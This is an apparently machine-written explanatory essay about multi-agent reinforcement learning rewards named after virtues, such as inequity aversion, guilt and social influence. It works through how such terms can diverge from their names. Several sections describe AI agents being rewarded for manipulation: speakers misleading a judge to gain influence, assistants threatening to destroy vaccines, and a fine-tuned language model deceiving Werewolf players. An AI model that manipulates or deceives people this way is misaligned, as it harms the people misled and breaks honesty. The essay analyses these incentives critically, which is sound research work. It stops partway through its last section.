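# Rewards named after social virtues that produce the opposite behaviour

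## What are virtue-named rewards, and when does behaviour contradict the name?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that brought high rewards more frequent. When several agents share a world and each collects only its own reward, they often use up shared resources or leave necessary work to others. Researchers have tried to fix this by adding a reward term, which is an extra amount combined with the points the agent earns in its task. They tend to give these terms virtue names, labels that suggest good conduct towards others.

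Researchers often name rewards after social virtues. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the name "inequity aversion" from behavioural economics for a term that subtracts points when an agent's payoff differs from others' payoffs. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewarded agents for how much their actions change what other agents do. *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a reward for kindness. Rewards from 2026 include an artificial guilt, a combined preference for altruism and fairness (*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*), and "empathetic influence" (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*), which credits an agent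 with a share of the others' average outcome.

The name of a reward term is a poor guide to what it rewards, so people who hear that an agent is kind or averse to inequity may expect behaviour that the term does not reward.

### How an agent learns

At each step of training, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward. The standard term for the rule it uses to pick actions is "policy" (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). In practice, a policy is a function that takes the agent's observation and gives a probability for every available action. For the agents discussed here, a neural network computes these probabilities from an image of the agent's surroundings. It might, for example, give a 30 per cent chance of stepping left. Before training, the network's settings are arbitrary, so the agent moves more or less at random.

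Policy gradient methods, a common family of training methods, compare the reward that follows an action with what the agent could have expected from that situation. If the reward was higher than expected, the algorithm adjusts the network slightly to make the action more probable in that situation; if it was lower, the algorithm makes the action less probable. Over millions of steps, the policy shifts towards whatever behaviour was rewarded.

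The algorithm gives later rewards less weight, usually by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay. Jaques and colleagues set this factor at 0.99, so an apple worth 1 point now is worth about 0.37 if it arrives a hundred steps later and about 0.05 after three hundred.

This procedure does not take the designer's intentions into account, so if two kinds of behaviour earn the same reward, training does not favour the one the designer had in mind. Murphy discusses reward hacking, where an agent maximises a badly specified reward and the user gets something unwanted. Virtue-named rewards can present a related but separate problem, in which the designer gets exactly the result they wanted, such as more apples for the group, but the agents behave in a way no one would expect from the reward's name.

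### Formula, behaviour and name

In its simplest form the addition looks like this:

total reward = task reward + weight × reward term

Hughes and colleagues call the task reward "extrinsic", the added reward "intrinsic", and their sum the agent's subjective reward. Jaques and colleagues weight each part separately. The algorithm receives only the total. The added reward may change nothing if its weight is tiny, or outweigh the task reward if its weight is huge. Mehta and Shah (2026) point out in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* that designers usually set this weight by hand.

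A reward term named guilt shows how a reward's formula and the behaviour it produces can differ from its name. The name suggests an agent that minds leaving its partner badly off. Two agents take turns choosing, for both of them, between a safe payoff and a gamble. If the chooser gambles and the partner ends up with less than the gamble's average payoff, the chooser loses 1.118 points for every point of that shortfall. Mehta and Shah estimated this weight from the happiness ratings of 40 people in a similar task.

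Now suppose the gamble gives each player either 30 or 10 points, on separate coin flips, while the safe option gives each player 8. The partner does better under the gamble whichever way the coin falls. But if the partner draws 10, which is 10 below the average of 20, the guilt term subtracts 11.18 points from the chooser's reward. If the chooser plays safe, the partner gets 8 and the term subtracts nothing. The guilt term therefore favours the safe option, even though it is worse for the partner.

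The guilt term alone does not determine the agent's behaviour. Gambling earns the chooser 20 points on average, minus an average penalty of 5.59, which leaves 14.41, compared with 8 for playing safe. A well-trained agent would therefore gamble despite the guilt term, and its partner would be better off. Behaviour also depends on the task rewards, the term's weight, what the other agents do and how far learning has progressed. Good behaviour does not prove that the term deserves its name, since the task reward may have produced it.

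### Cleanup and Harvest

Most of the experiments with virtue-named rewards use one or both of two small video games, Cleanup and Harvest, in the form that Hughes and colleagues gave them. Both are social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. For games that unfold over many steps, the researchers make this precise with three conditions. Universal cooperation must pay better than universal defection. It must also pay better than cooperating while everybody else defects. And defecting must pay more than cooperating either when few of the others cooperate, in which case the motive is fear of being exploited, or when many of them do, in which case it is greed. (Both may hold at once.)

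*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same three conditions and tests large language models on versions of both games with hidden rules.

In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents move around a grid, and each sees only a 15-by-15-square window. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. In both games, agents gain points only by eating apples, which are worth 1 point each.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. The more waste builds up in the river, the more slowly apples grow, and once waste covers 40 per cent of the river, none grow at all. Every episode starts just past that point, so somebody has to clean the river, which earns no reward, before anybody can eat.

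In Harvest, which has no river, an eaten apple may grow back, with a chance that depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. With three or more, the chance is 5 per cent per step, an average wait of 20 steps. With two it is 2 per cent, or 50 steps, and with one it is 0.5 per cent, or 200 steps. With none it is zero, so eating the last apple in a patch leaves it empty for the rest of the episode.

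Agents in both games also have a fining beam. A hit takes 1 point from the agent that fires and 50 from the agent it strikes. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) explains that the beam is meant for punishing free-riders, who enjoy what others provide without contributing, but an agent can aim it at anyone. Together the two agents lose 51 points, equivalent to 51 apples, and the gap between their scores shifts by 49 in favour of the one that fired. For an agent that maximises only its own apples, a shot is a small loss unless it changes what the target does next, for instance by keeping it off a patch. The same shot might be a sanction that protects the apples or an act of spite, which means accepting a loss to lower another's payoff with no material gain to oneself. Both change the points identically at the moment of firing, so distinguishing them requires looking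 at whom the agent hits, when, and what follows.

The rules vary from paper to paper. Hughes and colleagues deduct the 1 point only for a hit, whereas Jaques and colleagues deduct it for every shot. Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) also deducts a point for cleaning, and its beam removes the target from play for 25 steps in addition to the fine. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), the Harvest beam removes its target from play for a while, without a fine. These differences make scores and counts of how often agents fire hard to compare across papers.

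### Why selfish learners do badly

If a spell of cleaning in Cleanup makes ten extra apples grow and all five agents share them equally, the cleaner gets two. It might have eaten three by spending the same time in the field, so cleaning is the worse choice for an agent with no added reward term, even though the group gains ten apples. The cleaner would probably get less than an equal share, because it is at the river while the others are among the apples. Each agent does best if another one cleans, and if all of them learn this, none of them gets any apples.

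In Harvest, agents are tempted to eat apples that they should leave in place. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a point immediately, but all five agents later lose the apples that would have grown there. An agent that leaves the apple also gains nothing if a neighbour eats it two steps later.

Learning adds further difficulties. The benefit of a clean river or a spared apple arrives long after the action that produced it, discounted and mixed with the effects of everything that happened in between, so the algorithm has trouble connecting the two (the credit assignment problem). The other agents are also changing their policies, so an action that earned a high reward earlier may no longer do so. Hughes and colleagues name two obstacles: agents have to find a cooperative arrangement as a group, and they have to connect a rewarding defection with its delayed bad consequences.

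This explains the appeal of an extra reward term, which can immediately reward or penalize an agent for something whose effect on the apples would take hundreds of steps to show. But the term responds only to what its formula measures, and things that are easy to measure, such as a gap between two scores or a change in another agent's action, may accompany good conduct in one situation and bad conduct in another.

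### Indifference, reversal and unfinished learning

To say that behaviour "contradicts the name" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

A reward term is indifferent when it gives the same reward for conduct that fits its name and conduct that contradicts it. For example, a telephone company might give its staff a "customer care bonus" for every caller who changes tariff after talking to them. A clerk earns the same bonus for moving a pensioner to a cheaper plan as for talking the pensioner into a more expensive one. The bonus neither encourages nor discourages cheating customers, so if the more expensive plan also carries a sales commission, the commission determines which plan the clerk recommends.

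A worse case is reversal, where the reward is higher for conduct that contradicts its name than for conduct that fits it. Suppose a hospital gives a yearly "openness award" to the ward with the fewest recorded errors. A ward that records every error will lose to one that hides its errors. Staff who respond to the award will become less open, and the effect will be stronger the more they value the award.

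Both definitions compare the reward that the term alone gives to two courses of action in the same situation, so they can be checked on paper before any training, as with the guilt term above. A finding applies to the situations compared and may not extend to others. A term can reward good conduct in Cleanup and show reversal in Harvest, or do both within a single game depending on who is ahead, so anyone who claims that a term shows reversal should specify where.

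A third possibility is that the formula is not at fault and agents act against the name because they have not finished learning. Hughes and colleagues give their agents between eight and ten actions, including firing the beam. An untrained agent that chooses each action equally often will fire 100 times or more in an episode, and some of those shots will reduce a bystander's score by 50 points. The agent does this because it has not yet learned to stop, not because a reward term has taught it to shoot, though an observer could easily mistake the behaviour for malice. More training may fix the problem, but an agent can also get stuck in a bad habit because every small change lowers its score.

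The two cases differ in whether the agent would earn more total reward by switching to a policy that fits the name while every other agent kept its own policy. If it would, the fault lies in the learning. If it would earn the same or less, more training gives it no reason to change, and the formula and the task should be examined. Behaviour midway through training is weak evidence for either case. According to *Gossip Agents*, earlier work on Harvest found that agents pass through distinct stages and use the beam quite differently at the end than at the beginning.

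### The as-if defense

Researchers who name rewards after virtues seldom mean the names literally. If critics object that a grid-world agent cannot be kind or fair, these researchers can reply that the names describe only behaviour. For example, they use "inequity aversion" to claim only that an agent trained on that term behaves as if it disliked inequity, whether or not it feels anything.

This as-if defense, which comes in several versions, is a reasonable reply to worries about consciousness or motive. It justifies the name by the agent's behaviour alone, with no claim about its inner life, so the behaviour has to match the name. If an agent with a fairness term fines others for no gain, or an agent with an influence term leads others into losses, it is not behaving as if it had the virtue, and the defender has already given up any other grounds for the name.

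Whether behaviour seems to contradict a reward's name also depends on which name is used. Hughes and colleagues say that their two penalties may be thought of, colloquially, as "reductionist models" of envy (the penalty for having less than others) and guilt (the penalty for having more). An agent that fires at a richer neighbour might well surprise someone who was told it is averse to inequity, but not someone who was told it is envious.

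## What does a social influence reward pay for?

The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues increases with how much an agent changes another agent's behaviour, regardless of whether the change raises or lowers the other agent's score.

### From counterfactual actions to a reward

The agent that earns the reward is called the influencer here, and the other agent is its neighbour. If the influencer has just stepped left, for example, the neighbour's network takes that step as an input, along with the neighbour's own view of the game and its memory of earlier steps. The network then outputs a probability for each action the neighbour might take next.

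The training program then reruns the neighbour's network several times, each time replacing the influencer's action with another it could have taken, such as a step to the right, and leaving everything else unchanged. These alternatives are called counterfactual actions. The program averages the resulting probabilities, weighting each counterfactual action by its probability under the influencer's policy. The result is the neighbour's average policy, which is what an observer would expect of the neighbour without knowing what the influencer did.

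The reward is the distance between the neighbour's actual probabilities and this average. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

influence reward = sum over the neighbour's actions a of p(a | influencer's action) × log₂ [ p(a | influencer's action) / p(a) ]

Here p(a | influencer's action) is the probability that the neighbour takes action a given what the influencer actually did, and p(a) is the probability of a under the average policy. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. It is never negative, and it is zero if the neighbour would have behaved the same way whatever the influencer did. An influencer with several neighbours receives the sum of the results for each.

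This formula includes the influencer's own apples, through the task reward, but not the neighbour's. Jaques and colleagues treat this as a practical strength, because inequity-averse agents must see one another's rewards, while influencers need only see one another's actions. But it also means that the influence term does not depend on whether the neighbour gains or loses. In their conclusion, they suggest that agents might one day simulate how their actions affect another agent's expected reward, and they use the word "empathy" only for that extension.

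Other researchers have designed influence rewards that take the agents' returns into account. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes an agent that keeps a running total of how much another agent's actions have raised or lowered its expected return. The agent then earns a reward for affecting the other's return in the same direction. Unlike the divergence, this total can be negative, so it distinguishes help from harm.

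### Why the average is mutual information

The formula above gives the reward for one action. The average reward over the influencer's actions in a given situation equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

The proof takes two lines. Mutual information is the average, over all pairs of actions, of the logarithm of

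p(both actions) / [ p(influencer's action) × p(neighbour's action) ]

The probability of both actions is the probability of the influencer's action times the probability of the neighbour's action given the influencer's. Substituting this product into the numerator cancels the influencer's probability and leaves the ratio from the influence reward inside the logarithm. The average weights each of the influencer's actions by how often it occurs.

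Jaques and colleagues reward each action's influence rather than the average because this makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions had an effect. They add that whether the trained policy ends up with high mutual information depends on how learning goes.

### The same reward for help and harm

Suppose the influencer stands in a narrow passage between its neighbour and a patch with ten apples. A patch with one apple is on the neighbour's other side. If the influencer steps aside, the neighbour heads for the ten apples with a probability of 95 per cent and for the single apple with a probability of 5 per cent. If the influencer stays in the way, these probabilities are reversed. The influencer does each half the time, so the neighbour's average policy is 50/50.

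Stepping aside multiplies the probability of the good choice by 1.9 (from 50 to 95 per cent) and that of the bad choice by 0.1 (from 50 to 5). The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are about 0.926 and −3.322, so the reward is

0.95 × 0.926 + 0.05 × (−3.322) ≈ 0.71 bits

If the influencer blocks the passage, the probabilities of the neighbour's two choices swap, and the sum is still 0.71 bits. It would be the same if the full patch held a thousand apples, provided the neighbour's probabilities did not change. The mutual information is also 0.71 bits, because seeing the influencer's action reduces uncertainty about the neighbour's choice from 1 bit, as for a fair coin toss, to 0.29 bits.

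Jaques and colleagues also tried other ways of comparing the distributions and found that the results still held. Their best basic agents used the Jensen–Shannon divergence in Cleanup and pointwise mutual information in Harvest. Neither measure would distinguish the two acts in the passage, because neither takes payoffs into account.

Helping and harming earn the same reward only if the influencer does both equally often. Suppose instead that it steps aside nine times out of ten. The neighbour then goes for the full patch 86 per cent of the time on average, so stepping aside barely changes the neighbour's expected behaviour and earns 0.06 bits. Blocking the passage changes it far more and earns 2.42 bits, about forty times as much. The influence term therefore shows reversal for an influencer that usually helps, while one that obstructs nine times out of ten would earn more for helping, by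 the same margin. Since the rarer act always earns more, training on the influence term alone would push this agent towards helping and obstructing equally often.

In a real game the task reward also affects the influencer's behaviour, and the influencer need not vary that behaviour at random. The average policy depends on how the influencer's behaviour appears to the neighbour. An influencer that reacts to something the neighbour cannot see is therefore unpredictable to the neighbour, even if it follows a strict rule.

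### An agent that moved only for apples

That is roughly what happened in Cleanup. In the basic experiment, one to four of the five agents were influencers, meaning they received the influence reward. They acted first at each step, the other agents could see what they did, and the training program had direct access to the other agents' networks. Jaques and colleagues gradually raised the weight of the influence reward during training. They compared these groups with agents trained by A3C, a standard policy gradient method, and with agents that could see one another's actions but received no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped, but the groups with the influence reward eventually scored significantly higher in both games.

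To find out why, the researchers watched recordings of high-scoring groups. In one Cleanup group with a single influencer, the other agents wandered while waiting for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. A neighbour that saw the influencer move could infer that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own view, and an agent busy at the river could infer that no apples had grown yet if the influencer was standing still. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of honeybees, and they saw something similar in Harvest.

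The formula explains why an influencer might stop moving at random. Random steps reveal nothing about where the apples are, so a neighbour trained to collect apples learns to ignore them, and the influencer earns no reward for them. Once the influencer moves only to reach apples, its steps show where apples are, which gives the neighbour a reason to respond to them.

### Box Trapped

In a smaller test with a simpler layout, one agent is locked in a box. The other can open the box with a special action or eat the apples outside, which never run out. Agents trained without the influence reward opened the box in 0 per cent of runs. With the reward, they opened it in 88 per cent, usually within the first few steps, and the recorded influence reward jumped when the box opened.

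Jaques and colleagues conclude that the reward works as expected because it encourages an action with a strong "and in this case, prosocial" effect. But opening the box was the only special action available, and it happened to be kind. The opener also gave up almost nothing, since two agents cannot exhaust an endless supply of apples. The result is good evidence that the agent seeks influence, but it cannot show whether the agent prefers helpful influence, because the game had no equally powerful way to do harm. A second button that locked a free agent in would have tested that. Under the formula, pressing it would also earn the reward, as long as it changed what the other agent did next.

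### Models of other agents and the final scores

The basic method can compute the reward only with access to the neighbour's network. In a later experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a model of the other agents, a second network that learns to predict their next actions from what the agent has seen. The agent runs its counterfactual actions through this model and rewards itself for the effect it predicts. Every agent can now influence every other, with a delay of one step.

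An influencer earns the reward only for neighbours it can see, because predictions about agents out of sight are poor. An agent with a bad model of other agents would be rewarded for influence it does not have. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction could encourage agents to stay close together, and they find that reasonable because people also seek company.

The table gives the final group scores that Jaques and colleagues report, with the earlier result for inequity aversion.

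| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, no added reward term | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

The basic influence reward more than doubled the A3C score in both games. The version that uses a model of other agents more than quadrupled the score in Cleanup but raised it by only about a fifth in Harvest. No version of the influence reward beat inequity aversion in both games.

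These scores are for the best settings found by random search, each run from five random starting points. In Harvest, the researchers also excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such runs score very well because the patches last longer with one fewer agent harvesting, and the researchers did not want to count that as cooperation. The influence groups still scored higher when the researchers multiplied the scores by an index of equality between the agents.

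*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a later thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity with empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. It found no conclusive evidence that such added rewards changed the outcome in Cleanup or Harvest under a different training method, PPO. This is weak evidence against the original result, because the thesis did not tune its settings and PPO failed altogether in Harvest, but it suggests that the gains depend on the training method and careful tuning.

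### What made influence helpful in these games

The higher scores are real, but nothing in the influence formula steers agents towards helping, so the help must have come from the rest of the set-up.

The influencer's movements were a reliable sign of apples partly because its neighbours were rewarded for collecting them. An agent that learns from its apple count will follow another's movements only as long as that brings it apples, so an influencer has to lead others to apples to keep them following. (Jaques and colleagues make a stricter version of this argument for influence through messages.) The influencer was also rewarded for apples, so it walked towards them to eat them, and its movements showed where they were without any intention to inform.

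In Cleanup, however, the best setting for basic influence also gave the neighbour the influence reward, so the neighbour was rewarded for being swayed in any direction. Its responses in that setting are therefore weaker evidence that responding brought it apples.

The reward may also have raised the group's score simply by helping its members learn better, regardless of their motives. Jaques and colleagues point out that learning gets noisier as the number of agents grows, and that tying the agents' actions together can reduce the noise.

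Harmful influence is possible in both games. An agent in Harvest can stand between a neighbour and a patch, or fire the fining beam to keep the neighbour away. Frequent hits would have lowered the group score. But a neighbour that had learned to avoid a known shooter would miss out on apples without any further shots, and the shooter would earn influence reward whenever its approach drove the neighbour away.

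Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that whether the reward always leads to cooperation may depend on the environment, the task and the balance between task and influence rewards, and that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way". Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* that the influencer earns its reward "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets".

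### Empowerment over somebody else

Jaques and colleagues also describe their reward in terms that sound much less friendly. To the extent that the influence reward approximates mutual information, they write, it rewards the influencer for "having empowerment over j's actions", where j is the neighbour. Empowerment is the greatest mutual information an agent could achieve between its own actions and what it later observes. An agent has a lot of it when its choices make a visible difference and none when they don't.

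Shah and colleagues describe an "altruistic" agent that picks actions that increase another agent's empowerment. As they stress, this is not the same as maximising the altruistic agent's own ability to influence the other.

Two video game characters show how little a liking for influence reveals about an agent's intentions. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a companion for the player. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built an enemy on the same principle. Each character chooses its moves by a weighted sum of its own empowerment, the player's empowerment and its influence over what the player will perceive:

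| Character | Own empowerment | Player's empowerment | Influence over the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Enemy | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

Influence has a positive weight for both the companion and the enemy, which keeps each close enough to affect the player. The sign on the player's own empowerment then determines whether the character helps or harms the player. The companion can shoot an attacker or step into the line of fire, while the enemy pushes the player into lava and blocks the way out. An enemy given the power to heal still pushed the player into the lava, then healed the player enough to prevent death but not enough to allow an escape.

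The comparison with Cleanup is loose, because these characters calculate their moves rather than learn them, and their influence term concerns what the player perceives rather than what the player does next. Still, the two characters differ in sign in the middle column, and the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues has nothing that corresponds to that column.

### Is "social influence" a virtue name?

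Social influence is not, on its face, a virtue. In ordinary English, it includes setting a good example, but also peer pressure, sales talk and threats. The name describes the formula accurately, because the agent receives a larger reward when it has more influence on others. An agent that blocks a passage to make its neighbour turn round is exercising social influence, so this behaviour fits the name.

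The claims made about the reward gave its name a kinder meaning. Jaques and colleagues introduce it as a mechanism for achieving coordination and communication, and coordination is easily mistaken for cooperation. Mutual information measures coordination in the limited sense that one agent's actions depend on the other's. But a mugger and a victim are coordinated in this sense too, since the victim hands over the wallet when the mugger shows the knife. Jaques and colleagues distinguish the two ideas, writing that agents in these games must learn both to coordinate and to cooperate.

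Later summaries describe the influence reward less carefully. The survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists it among studies in which cooperation arises from social behaviour and intrinsic motivation. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) group a "taste for social influence" with inequity aversion and other motivations that promote cooperation in Cleanup. They explain that such motivations are useful because they make otherwise selfish agents "care about one another". The influence reward did promote cooperation in Cleanup, so it belongs on the list, but this explanation does not fit it, because an agent is rewarded for affecting how its neighbour acts, whether or not the neighbour benefits.

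*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) draws on influence-based rewards to get agents to explore. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a related reward as letting one agent "take control of other interested agents". The agents in that paper also share a single team reward, so an agent that misled a teammate into hurting the team's results would also lower its own reward.

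The name "social influence" is therefore accurate when read literally, but it misleads anyone who takes it as the name of a virtue and expects agents to care about one another. At best, the formula does not distinguish helping from hindering, and in the passage example it gives a habitual helper forty times as much reward for getting in the way as for helping.

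## When does paying for influence mean paying for manipulation?

In the passage example, an influencer could earn the same reward for stepping aside for a neighbour as for blocking its way. To classify blocking as manipulation, one has to look at the neighbour's payoff, which the influence formula leaves out.

### Manipulation and cooperation incentives

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) examines AI assistants that learn what their users want by watching them act. An assistant can sometimes gain more by interfering with another assistant's user than by observing that user. Ward's informal summary, which has the same title, defines the incentive to interfere using influence diagrams, which are graphs of the players' decisions, their payoffs and what depends on what.

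An agent has an influence incentive over a variable if playing a policy other than its best one would have changed the variable, however the other players then adapted. When the variable is another player's action, the agent has a manipulation incentive if the influence lowers that player's utility and a cooperation incentive if the influence raises it. Neither term implies that anyone lies or means harm, and both cover influence that is only a side effect of a policy the agent follows for other reasons.

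Manipulation lowers another agent's payoff, so identifying it depends on what that payoff is compared with. An influencer that blocks the passage leaves its neighbour worse off than if it had stepped aside or stayed away. Stepping aside leaves the neighbour no better off than an empty passage would, so it counts as help only when compared with blocking.

Unexpectedly, even a truthful message can count as manipulation. In the earlier Cleanup example, an agent that spends a while cleaning the river gets two apples for it and gives up three. Anyone who persuades it to clean lowers its payoff and has therefore manipulated it, although the group ends up with more apples.

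A commenter on Ward's summary objects that almost any message to a group makes somebody worse off, so the definition of manipulation covers nearly all such messages. In Harvest, for example, a signal that leads one neighbour to a full patch deprives another of the apples it would have found there. One could answer by applying the definition to one target at a time. The signal would then count as cooperation with the first neighbour and manipulation of the second. The influence reward adds the two effects together.

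### The listener who may ignore a message

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages, unlike influence through actions, cannot be uncooperative. In their second experiment, every agent sends a symbol at each step, which the other agents receive at the next step. The symbols have no built-in meaning. One part of each agent's network chooses movements and learns from the task reward alone. Another part chooses symbols and learns from the influence reward, which the researchers can mix with the task reward. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the symbol-choosing part on the influence reward alone, so agents learned which symbols to send only from how much those symbols changed what other agents did.

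A listener is free to ignore a symbol, whereas an agent cannot ignore a neighbour that stands in its way. Only the task reward shapes the listener's movements, so the listener will learn to respond to a symbol only if responding brings it points. Jaques and colleagues therefore expect influential messages to contain useful information.

To test this, they sampled 100 training conditions with different settings and random seeds, and compared how much messages swayed agents with how much task reward those agents earned. The correlation was .67 in Cleanup and .34 in Harvest, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Influence therefore goes along with about 45 per cent of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12 per cent in Harvest (the squares of the correlations). They also found that a speaker's influence rose above its average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps, which suggests that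 listeners respond selectively.

This evidence supports the argument, but the correlation could have another cause. Good training settings might make agents both better at finding apples and more responsive to one another. The test also compares listeners that respond a lot with listeners that respond little, so it does not show what the same listeners would have earned from a fully honest speaker.

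Jaques and colleagues note that their agents meet repeatedly, so a speaker that sends unreliable symbols loses influence as listeners learn to ignore them. They warn that one-off encounters may not offer this protection.

A listener that has learned how reliable the messages are cannot do worse on average than one that hears nothing, because it can always ignore them. But the messages can still be much less useful than the truth.

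### A judge and a speaker rewarded for influence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing how often it produces each finding for guilty and for innocent defendants. The judge knows these rates, and the prosecutor must report the finding honestly.

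With no investigation, the judge always acquits and is right 70 per cent of the time. An investigation that reveals everything leads to a conviction in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor's best design raises this to 60 per cent, even though the judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent.

The following calculation is not in Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper. It replaces the prosecutor with a speaker that earns only the influence reward for its messages and nothing for convictions. The judge stands for a listener that has learned from many cases how far to trust each message.

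Suppose the judge convicts in a share q of all cases, and each message settles the verdict. A message that leads to a conviction raises the probability of that verdict from q to 1, which earns log₂(1/q) bits. A message that leads to an acquittal earns log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives

average influence = q × log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) × log₂(1/(1 − q))

The average is zero if the verdict never varies, and it peaks at 1 bit when the judge convicts half the time.

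If the speaker is truthful, the judge convicts in 30 per cent of cases and every verdict is correct. The average influence is

0.3 × 1.737 + 0.7 × 0.515 ≈ 0.88 bits

Now suppose the speaker sends "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for two in seven innocent ones, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5 of all cases. After this message, the probability of guilt is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the judge convicts. The average influence rises to 1 bit. The judge wrongly convicts in 20 per cent of all cases, so 80 per cent of verdicts are correct.

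If the speaker instead sends "guilty" for three in seven of the innocent defendants, the judge hears it in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of cases. The probability of guilt is now 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, just enough to convict. The average influence is

0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 ≈ 0.97 bits

Only 70 per cent of verdicts are correct, the same as with no messages at all.

A judge can convict half of the defendants and still be right less than 80 per cent of the time. If a speaker sends "guilty" for five in six guilty defendants and five in fourteen innocent ones, it also earns 1 bit, but the judge is right only 70 per cent of the time.

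| Speaker sends "guilty" for | Judge convicts | Correct verdicts | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (no messages) | 0% | 70% | 0 bits |
| the guilty only | 30% | 100% | 0.88 bits |
| all the guilty, 2 in 7 innocent | 50% | 80% | 1.00 bits |
| 5 in 6 guilty, 5 in 14 innocent | 50% | 70% | 1.00 bits |
| all the guilty, 3 in 7 innocent | 60% | 70% | 0.97 bits |

The truthful speaker earns less than any of the three misleading ones, which is backwards if the reward is meant to encourage "useful communication". Two speakers earn the same reward, 1 bit, although one of them is much more useful to the judge.

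None of these speakers manipulates the judge when compared with silence, because the share of correct verdicts never drops below 70 per cent, but all three misleading speakers do when compared with truthful messages, since they lower that share by 20 or 30 percentage points. The free-listener argument applies only to the comparison with silence. Truthful messages are the more demanding comparison and, in this example, the more reasonable one, because the speaker knows the facts and could report them without losing anything.

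Repeated interaction does not solve the problem. After a thousand cases with the speaker that calls two in seven innocent defendants guilty, the judge will know that "guilty" is right six times in ten, and convicting will still be the better response. Repetition matters more when "guilty" is right exactly half the time, because the judge then gains nothing by convicting and a learning agent might stop convicting. The speaker can prevent this by misleading slightly less often.

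How much a speaker gains by misleading depends on how common guilt is. A truthful speaker would already earn the maximum of 1 bit if half of all defendants were guilty, but only 0.47 bits if one in ten were. In the second case, a speaker could earn 0.72 bits by accusing one innocent defendant for every guilty one, and the judge would then be right 90 per cent of the time, the same as if the speaker had said nothing.

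In Cleanup, the equivalent would be a speaker that sometimes announces apples when there are none. Jaques and colleagues do not report such false alarms. They did find that speakers with the influence reward matched their symbols to their own actions more consistently than speakers without it, but a speaker can do this and still mislead others about where the apples are.

### Threats, and listeners that cannot ignore

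Being free to ignore a message protects a listener less if the speaker can also act. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two people, each with an AI assistant, want different proportions of two vaccines. Each person states a preference, and the assistants then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can change what the other learns about its user by threatening to destroy all the vaccines. The threatened person does best by giving in rather than revealing their true preference.

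This threat passes the test Jaques and colleagues set for messages. It contains useful information, because a listener who ignores it could lose everything. Yet the listener would have been better off without it. In the experiment with symbols, the influence reward did not apply to movements, so it gave agents no reason to carry out threats. An agent rewarded for influence through both messages and actions would lack that safeguard.

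Some researchers also reward the listener for responding. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) simulate two agents that move along a circle and sense little more than whether they have just crossed something. In one version, each agent is rewarded both for influencing the other and for being influenced by it. The reward is based on the mutual information between an agent's actions and what it then observes of the other, and between what it observes and its own next actions. A listener can therefore gain from responding to a message even if the message isn't useful.

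According to Fernando and colleagues, motivations of this kind can bring about cooperation even when only one agent earns a task reward, and earns it for what the other agent does. They present this as a benefit and report no harm to the agent doing the work. But if the work had drawbacks for that agent, the same responsiveness would leave it worse off, and the influence reward would give it no incentive to stop.

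### Agents that did harm

The clearest case of an influence reward leading trained agents to harm others comes from language models. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play One Night Werewolf, in which players discuss who among them is secretly a werewolf and then vote. The trained model played the Minion, who knows the werewolf's identity and wins if the werewolf does. It picked an innocent player as its target and earned a reward when the others voted for that player rather than the werewolf.

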